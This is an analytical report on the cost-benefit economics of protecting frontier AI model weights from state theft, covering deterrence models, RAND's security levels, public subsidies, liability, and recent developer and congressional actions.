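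Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that experts can't produce valid probabilities for what attackers will do, because attackers often know things the defender doesn't. Suppose an AI developer estimates a 50% chance that a state will try to steal its model weights and a 10% chance that an attempt will succeed, which gives a 5% chance of theft. The state has a tool with a 10% chance of working against the developer's systems. It can test the tool beforehand on the same commercial software, and it attacks only if the tool works. Every attack then succeeds, and the true chance of theft is 10%, twice the developer's estimate.

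SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's remedy, a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. Ebel and Mitra's two-sided game works this way, so treating the threat as fixed is a fault of the one-sided model, not of security economics in general. But in their game both sides agree on the chance that an attempt succeeds. A developer that believes it has pushed this chance below the attacker's threshold won't deter a state that knows of a flaw the developer has missed.

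### Bounded losses and risk neutrality

Economists can drop the assumption of risk neutrality. Huang, Hu and Behara (2008), in *An economic analysis of the optimal information security investment*, study the budget of a risk-averse firm. In the customer-database example, where a breach would cost $1 million, a risk-neutral firm spends about $112,000. If the firm has total assets of $1.2 million and its owners dislike each halving of their wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion, the best budget rises to about $153,000.

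The best budget doesn't always rise with risk aversion, although Gordon and Loeb write that it does. Under their own assumptions, no finite budget rules out a breach. The worst outcome is therefore a breach at any budget, and spending on defences adds to the loss, so an owner who cared only about the worst outcome would spend nothing.

The calculation can still be useful when the loss is very large. Suppose stolen weights could cause a loss of between $1 billion and $100 billion. On the halving curve, where each $40,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, the best budget varies by only about $266,000 across that range. With a Class I function and β = 1, it varies roughly tenfold. But if the defender can't put an upper limit on the loss, the expected loss may be infinite, and then every finite budget looks too small.

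The loss of a particular model's weights also happens only once. A developer can still reason sensibly about that risk, but it has no record of repeated losses to check its estimates against, as a bank that suffers card fraud every year does. RAND (2024), citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

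### A gain in power instead of money

The attacker in Ebel and Mitra's model compares a financial gain with a financial cost. For a state attacker, the gain (G) can stand for the most the state would give up to have the weights, whatever its reasons. The formulas stay the same, but G may be far higher than any market price, and the defender can't observe it.

In the main two-sided example, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and is worth $70,000 to the attacker, each attempt costs $3,500, and the firm's vulnerability is 0.5. The table shows the effect of raising the attacker's gain tenfold and then a hundredfold while holding the other inputs fixed. The Class II function uses the same α as the Class I function.

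| Attacker's gain | Chance of success that deters | Price of deterrence, Class I | Price of deterrence, Class II | Firm's expected loss if it spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | 4.9% | $73,000 | $34,000 | $92,800 |
| $700,000 | 0.5% | $649,000 | $66,000 | $99,300 |
| $7,000,000 | 0.05% | $5.3 million | $99,700 | $99,900 |

With the Class I function, a tenfold increase in the attacker's gain raises the cost of deterrence to more than six times the cost of a breach. The firm does best to spend nothing, even though the attacker will then succeed more than 99% of the time. With the Class II function, the same increase only doubles the cost of deterrence, which is still worth paying. Even when the gain is a hundred times the original, deterrence is barely worth its cost.

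If the attacker's gain rises tenfold, the firm has to cut the chance of a successful attack to about a tenth of its previous level to maintain deterrence. Each such cut multiplies the cost of deterrence by about eight or nine under the Class I function, but adds about $33,000 under the Class II function. Deterrence stops being worthwhile at a gain of about $91,000 under Class I and about $7.1 million under Class II.

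The Class I result also depends on the loss staying at $100,000. If harm to outsiders raised the total loss tenfold along with the attacker's gain, an undefended system would cost everyone about $993,000 on average, and deterrence at $649,000 would be worthwhile again. A firm that counts only its own losses may therefore give up on deterrence even when it would benefit society overall.

### The unknown shape of the breach function

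A firm would struggle to tell which of these two curves it faces. After $10,000 of spending, an attempt has a 23% chance of success under the Class I function and a 25% chance under the Class II function, a difference that few firms could measure. After $66,500, the chances are 5.3% and 0.5% respectively, but the curves differ this clearly only where successes are rare and data are scarce.

Testing could in principle settle the matter, but to be 95% confident that an attempt succeeds less than 0.5% of the time, a firm would need to see about 600 independent test attacks fail, all by testers as capable as the state's own hackers. The Japanese data on email viruses, which fitted Class II better, are no guide to success rates this low.

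The curve also differs from one attacker to another. RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could help an attacker steal weights, and warns that strong security against one category doesn't protect against the others. It judges eight of the 38 to be probably infeasible for criminal groups and weaker attackers but feasible for states. A developer could therefore block every method that criminals use, and record fewer break-ins, without much reducing a state's chance of success.

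Some defences against states also have to be built whole. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect the AI models they run from the most advanced state attackers. The design depends on dividing the system into separate parts and on hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A developer can improve its ordinary security a little at a time, but half of such a facility might achieve very little. In that case, the first dollars spent would add almost no security and later ones would add a great deal, which is the opposite of what Gordon and Loeb assume.

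### An attacker with a budget and no price limit

Some state operations may continue even when an attempt isn't worth its cost. Suppose an intelligence agency has orders to get the weights and a fixed sum to spend, and it keeps trying until the money runs out. Better defences then reduce the chance of theft but not the number of attempts, so no amount of defence spending would deter the agency.

If the agency can make 1,000 independent attempts, the developer can keep the overall chance of theft below 10% only if each attempt has about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Getting the chance that low in the main example would cost about $22 million with the Class I function and about $122,000 with the Class II function.

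Whether a state could make 1,000 attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. At that rate, 1,000 full operations would have used all their capacity for more than four years. But if an attempt means one run of an AI hacking agent at a few hundred dollars, 1,000 attempts would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

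Cheap attempts of this kind probably aren't independent, because copies of the same model tend to look for the same flaws. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's systems contain a flaw the model can exploit. If every run depends on that flaw, 20 runs have a 5% chance of success between them. If each run had its own separate 5% chance, the total would be 64%. A state can make its attempts more independent than most criminals can, because it can combine hacking with bribery, wiretaps and tampering with suppliers' equipment. A developer facing a state should therefore worry more about the variety of attempts than their number.

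A state also gets more chances over time. Dullien (2017), in *Repeated vs. single-round games in security*, argued that people who talk about raising the attacker's costs often forget that security is a repeated game. If a defence allows a 10% chance of theft each year, and the years are independent, the chance of a theft over five years is 41%. Most models have a short lead, which helps the developer because a theft in the fifth year would probably give the state little that it couldn't download.

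Raising the cost of an attempt still helps against an agency that can't be deterred. If each attempt costs twice as much, the same budget pays for 500 attempts instead of 1,000. With a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, this cuts the overall chance of theft from about 10% to about 5%.

### Fewer targets to turn to

A criminal who finds one firm too difficult can usually rob another. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argued that a targeted attacker needs victims whose wealth is visible and concentrated. Frontier weights meet both conditions, because developers announce their best models and publish the test results, and only a few companies have anything comparable. A developer therefore can't rely on being overlooked among millions of other victims.

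A state may still be able to choose its target. Suppose three developers in one country have similar models, and a state has a 10% chance of stealing whichever one it targets. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the state will go after one of the other two. The first developer is safer, but its country isn't, because the state still has a 10% chance of getting a model of similar quality. If one model is well ahead of the rest, the state has no equivalent target, so the developer has to make stealing that model unattractive.

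The state could also steal something other than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights on secured servers, while its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Better protection for weights may therefore lead a state to steal the methods for building them instead, which could save it years of work. The two-sided model can include these alternatives by measuring G relative to the state's next-best option, but a defender would have to know what that option is.

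### The steal-or-recreate test

Brundage's goal is to make weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. A state that could do either would then build its own model, however much it wanted one, so the goal doesn't require estimating what power is worth in money.

He thinks this is achievable because governments have protected their nuclear warheads well enough that building a bomb is more cost-effective than stealing one. One objection is that warheads sit unused while people use AI models all the time. He replies that the private keys behind secure internet connections are also in constant use, and that their owners routinely keep them safe, even those that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Weights have an advantage over keys because they take up terabytes and almost no one who uses a model needs direct access to them, so a developer could limit how fast data can leave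 the building. But a warhead is easier to protect in one respect, because its owner would notice that it was gone, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place.

If attempts are independent, cost c each and succeed with probability s, a successful theft costs c/s on average. Suppose an attempt costs $4 million, as in the earlier invented example, and training an equivalent model costs $1 billion. Stealing the model then costs as much on average as recreating it if each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success. To make theft ten times as expensive as recreating the model, the developer has to lower that chance to 0.04%.

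The test gets easier to pass as a model ages, because theft only has to cost more than recreating the model, which keeps getting cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the whole cost of training fell at that rate, the $1 billion model would cost $250 million to recreate after 16 months, and the theft's break-even chance of success would rise from 0.4% to 1.6%.

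The test assumes that the state can recreate the model and is willing to wait. A state without enough advanced chips can't train an equivalent for $1 billion, so theft could be its best option even if it cost far more than that. Even a state with enough chips may value the months saved by theft more than the money.

Past efforts to protect military secrets are also less encouraging than the nuclear example. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. China stole many of the plans, almost certainly for a small fraction of that sum. Unlike those plans, stolen weights would be ready to use.

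### Wrong numbers or a wrong method

The case for keeping the framework is that states also have to choose among operations. Even the most capable states mount few top-priority operations, and each one ties up skilled hackers and puts secret tools at risk. A state may therefore choose other operations over a theft that becomes more expensive or less likely to succeed, even if it could easily afford the theft.

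Cost–benefit analysis can also work when the attacker does not want money. *Benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism* sets out a framework for attackers who adapt to defences. It counts three benefits of a countermeasure: fewer attacks, a better chance of detecting those that happen, and less damage from those that succeed. The Gordon–Loeb model counts only the reduction in an attack's chance of success, so a defender that relied on it could reject a measure that mainly deters attacks.

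The case against the framework is that frontier weights are a nearly unique target, that nobody can put a price on what a state gains from them, and that they can be lost only once. Each problem has a partial remedy, but together they leave the defender no way to discover its mistakes. A bank that misjudges its thieves will see the error in its fraud figures, but a developer that underestimates a state's gain by a factor of ten may see nothing unusual until the weights are gone. In the Class I example, that error is the difference between a budget of $73,000 and one of $649,000.

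The models therefore fail against a state mostly because they assume a criminal attacker, who values the gain at a market price, makes a few attempts and has plenty of other victims to choose from. Cost-benefit reasoning still describes how a state chooses its targets, but it doesn't produce a reliable defence budget when the answer depends on very small breach probabilities or on a loss with no known limit. It can still help a developer compare defences. For example, a measure that doubles the cost of every attempt reduces the risk both from a state that compares the gain with the cost and from one that spends its whole budget regardless, whatever the model weights are worth to either.

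## How much developers and governments should spend on protecting weights

Developers and governments have to decide how much to spend on protecting weights from theft by a state, but no formula gives them a reliable figure. Strong protection costs far more than the guards and equipment alone, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer who pays for it.

### What protection costs

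Brundage thinks the direct costs of security, such as extra staff, hardware and software, are a smaller burden than the resulting delays to research and products. Restricting access to a model's weights reduces the number of employees who can contribute to the project, and dividing research into compartments means fewer people see each problem. Some traditional security methods could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. For example, requiring a security clearance for everyone at a frontier developer would exclude many foreign citizens on whom American companies depend.

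Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. If security slows a developer's research by a fraction x and its rivals keep their pace, a lead of m months lasts m/x months. A three-month lead would last a year with a 25% slowdown. A 50% slowdown, which Brundage calls untenable, would end it in six months, and annoyed researchers may leave for a competitor before then.

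The benefit to the developer is much less certain. If the public never learns of a theft, the developer may lose neither money nor reputation, even though the theft harms its users or its country.

Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, guessed in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that stopping the most capable states from stealing weights would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He said his estimate wasn't well calibrated. If he is right, a rival with the same budget that skipped this protection could spend 50% more on everything else. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons", in which the companies that invest most in security put themselves at a disadvantage.

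### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels (SL), one for each of its attacker categories. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
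| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND describes each of the first four security levels as likely to stop the attackers it is meant for. It says only that a system at the fifth level, SL5, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. At SL5, weights that aren't serving users would sit on a network with no outside connection, and strict rules would prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the network even to repair a critical fault.

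In 2024 RAND said no one could yet achieve SL5, and doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Developers would need new hardware that lets a model answer users without exposing its weights, and would have to rethink how they build data centres. RAND expected some of this work to take years. Ladish, drawing on an earlier version of the report, mentioned up to five years for some of the research.

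The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. If either group is right, spending on SL4 and SL5 would achieve little. The case for those levels depends on states being able to defeat SL3 but not a much stronger defence.

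The most controversial measures were those that would most slow work or change a company's culture. Some experts said weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that restricted software could reduce the conflict by letting researchers run and adjust a model without being able to copy it.

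### Why part of a defence may buy little

A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

Suppose a state tries to steal a developer's model weights in three ways, by hacking its software, bribing an employee and tampering with a supplier's equipment. Using invented numbers, assume each method has an independent 50% chance of success and costs $10 million to block, and a theft would cost the developer $60 million.

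| Methods blocked | Spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 87.5% | $52.5 million | $52.5 million |
| One | $10 million | 75% | $45 million | $55 million |
| Two | $20 million | 50% | $30 million | $50 million |
| Three | $30 million | 0% | $0 | $30 million |

The first $10 million saves only $7.5 million, but the last $10 million saves $30 million. A manager who judged each step by its own return would never start, although blocking all three methods would leave the developer $22.5 million better off. Returns rise with each step even if a blocked method still has a 5% chance of success. The developer therefore has to compare complete packages of measures rather than rely on the return on the next dollar.

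RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next. A developer that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work early, and it will then spend heavily for some time before its security against states improves much. Meanwhile, the lower levels are still worth having because they stop criminals.

### The gap between the developer and everyone else

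In the main two-sided example, deterrence costs about $649,400 with a Class I function when the attacker's gain is raised to $700,000. A firm that would lose $100,000 does best to spend nothing. If a theft would also cost outsiders $900,000, society as a whole would lose $1 million. These amounts are illustrative and far too small for a real developer.

| | No defence | Full deterrence |
|---|---|---|
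| Defence spending | $0 | $649,400 |
| Firm's expected loss | $99,300 | $0 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $893,500 | $0 |
| Total cost to everyone | $992,800 | $649,400 |

Deterrence is now worth its cost, but the firm would contribute at most $99,300. Outsiders, or a government acting for them, would have to pay the remaining $550,100, about 85% of the total, and would still have a net gain of about $343,400.

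A smaller subsidy might achieve nothing. If the government paid half of every dollar spent on defence, the firm would have to spend about $325,000 of its own money to avoid an expected loss of $99,300, so it would still remain undefended.

The case for public money also depends on the breach function. With a Class II function, deterrence would cost only about $66,000, and the firm would pay for it without help. The example also assumes that the state weighs its gain against its costs. If the state would spend its whole budget regardless, public money can lower the chance of theft but can't deter the attempt.

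The number of developers matters too. Suppose three firms have equivalent models and the state needs only one. Deterring attacks on all three would cost about $1.95 million, nearly twice the expected loss from a theft, so full deterrence would no longer be worthwhile. If only one or two were protected, the state could attack an unprotected firm. Ladish similarly argues for concentrating frontier development in fewer places, because each additional developer gives attackers another point of entry.

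### Who should pay

Research costs are the easiest to share, because several developers can use the same discovery. Brundage gives priority to confidential computing, which uses chip features to protect data while a computer is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Brundage suggests funding it with public and philanthropic money, giving chip companies tax credits and favouring the technology in government contracts. He also wants free, well-documented software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to take its weights.

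He compares this with nuclear security, where countries with better controls help others protect their weapons because almost no one benefits from a stolen bomb. Even if protection becomes cheaper, no one has to buy it. Developers' systems also differ, so each would have to adapt the shared designs at its own expense.

A subsidy can cover the cost of guards and hardware, but compensating a developer for lost time is harder. The government would have to estimate how much faster the developer's research would have gone without the security measures, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate. Some of the subsidy would also pay for security the developer would have bought anyway.

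Mandatory standards deal with competition more directly. If every developer in a country has to slow down by the same proportion, none loses its place to a domestic rival, but foreign rivals can catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones.

A security standard that slowed American research by 10% for a year would shorten that lead by 1.2 months. Assuming that a theft would erase the whole lead, and counting only months of lead, the standard would be worthwhile if it lowered that year's chance of theft by more than about 18 percentage points. With a 25% slowdown, it would have to lower the chance by more than 46 points. Counting the harm a thief could do with the model would strengthen the case for a standard. But the case is weaker if a theft erases only part of the lead, and stolen weights wouldn't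 give the thief the knowledge to build the next model.

Regulators would also have to decide what to require. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a basis for enforcement. It warns that a rigid list of measures can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. But a looser rule lets a company comply fully and still be insecure.

Under a liability law, regulators wouldn't have to choose the measures. If the firm in the example had to compensate outsiders in full, it would face a loss of $1 million and pay for deterrence. But if it had to cover less than about 62% of their losses, it would still do best to spend nothing. A firm with only $400,000 in assets would spend nothing even under full liability, since it couldn't lose more than it owned. To be compensated, victims would also have to discover the theft and connect it to their losses, which gives a developer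 a reason to keep quiet about a breach.

Ladish thinks SL5 requires heavy government involvement. His most specific reason is that a developer can't fully test its own defences. It can hire specialists to attack its systems, but it can't legally place spies among its staff or threaten its suppliers, as a foreign state might. Intelligence agencies know how to do these things, so they can better judge whether a defence would hold. Governments can also screen employees more thoroughly and put armed guards at data centres.

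Governments have often failed to protect their own secrets. Ladish cites Chinese hackers' theft of 22 million records from a US personnel database, as well as breaches of the NSA and the FBI. He thinks the best defensive engineers mostly work for technology companies, whose salaries governments find hard to match. Government control of frontier models would also put a very powerful technology in the hands of one institution. He therefore favours a partnership between governments and companies, but admits he has no clear plan for one.

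### Protecting fewer models, or protecting them for less time

Developers can reduce the cost by giving the strongest protection only to their most capable models. Brundage thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive. He would instead accept more inconvenience to secure the more sensitive models.

Distillation limits what protecting weights achieves. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies that spread their requests across many providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Protection therefore achieves most for models that outsiders can't query.

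An unreleased model that speeds up research is also the one a developer's own staff most want to use, so restricting access to it could be especially disruptive. If Brundage is right that even researchers rarely need direct access to the weights, developers can protect these models without giving up most of their value. They would also have to build the protection before training finished, when they might not yet know how capable the model would be.

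Defenders can also delay a theft until the weights are worth less. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. If hardware limited the data leaving the system to ten gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 200 days, slightly longer than the lead that 80,000 Hours reports.

Ten gigabytes holds about 2.5 billion tokens of text, at four bytes each. That would be plenty for a research team but possibly too little for a popular public service, which would have to run copies of the model on many systems. Each copy would have its own allowance, so a thief who could draw on ten systems at once would need only 20 days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

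Delaying theft is mainly useful against a state that wants to keep up in AI research, and a few months may be enough to keep it behind. Delay helps less against a thief who wants the model for a single attack.

### What developers and lawmakers are doing

Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI developers were between SL2 and SL3. He said that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people, and that the company planned to double it soon. RAND observed that year that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tied security to a model's capabilities but lacked concrete plans for achieving that security.

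A year later Brundage judged that developers were doing as much as they thought they could afford, but that this wouldn't be enough against the most capable states. Some developers acknowledged this and said they were gradually working towards protection against those states, while others weren't aiming for it.

In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one unnamed source in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Most of the cost of a faster effort like this is the other work those engineers would have done, as Brundage's argument predicts. Five people familiar with the company said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher,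 wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In October, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The company said its recent actions were evidence that its security programme was working. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

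Anthropic is also exposed through software it doesn't control. thezvi's newsletter *AI #192* reported in October that friendly testers had got into Slack, the company's internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' products. Reading messages falls far short of copying weights, but an intruder could learn who has access to the weights and how the company protects them.

Lawmakers have asked AI companies for information needed for any subsidy or standard. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government of threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In their letter to Amazon, the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had access to weights and what government support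 would help (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026).

In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended that the government and companies share information about threats, and recommended penalising those who illicitly extract abilities from American models. That second measure would raise the expected punishment for distillation, but it wouldn't pay for protecting weights.

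Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in letters dated 30 September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked what they were doing to prevent it. Reuters obtained the letters. In the agency's story, translated into French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper notes that few cases of weight theft are publicly known.

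Khanna argued that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. He warned that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Harm on that scale would far exceed what the companies themselves could lose.
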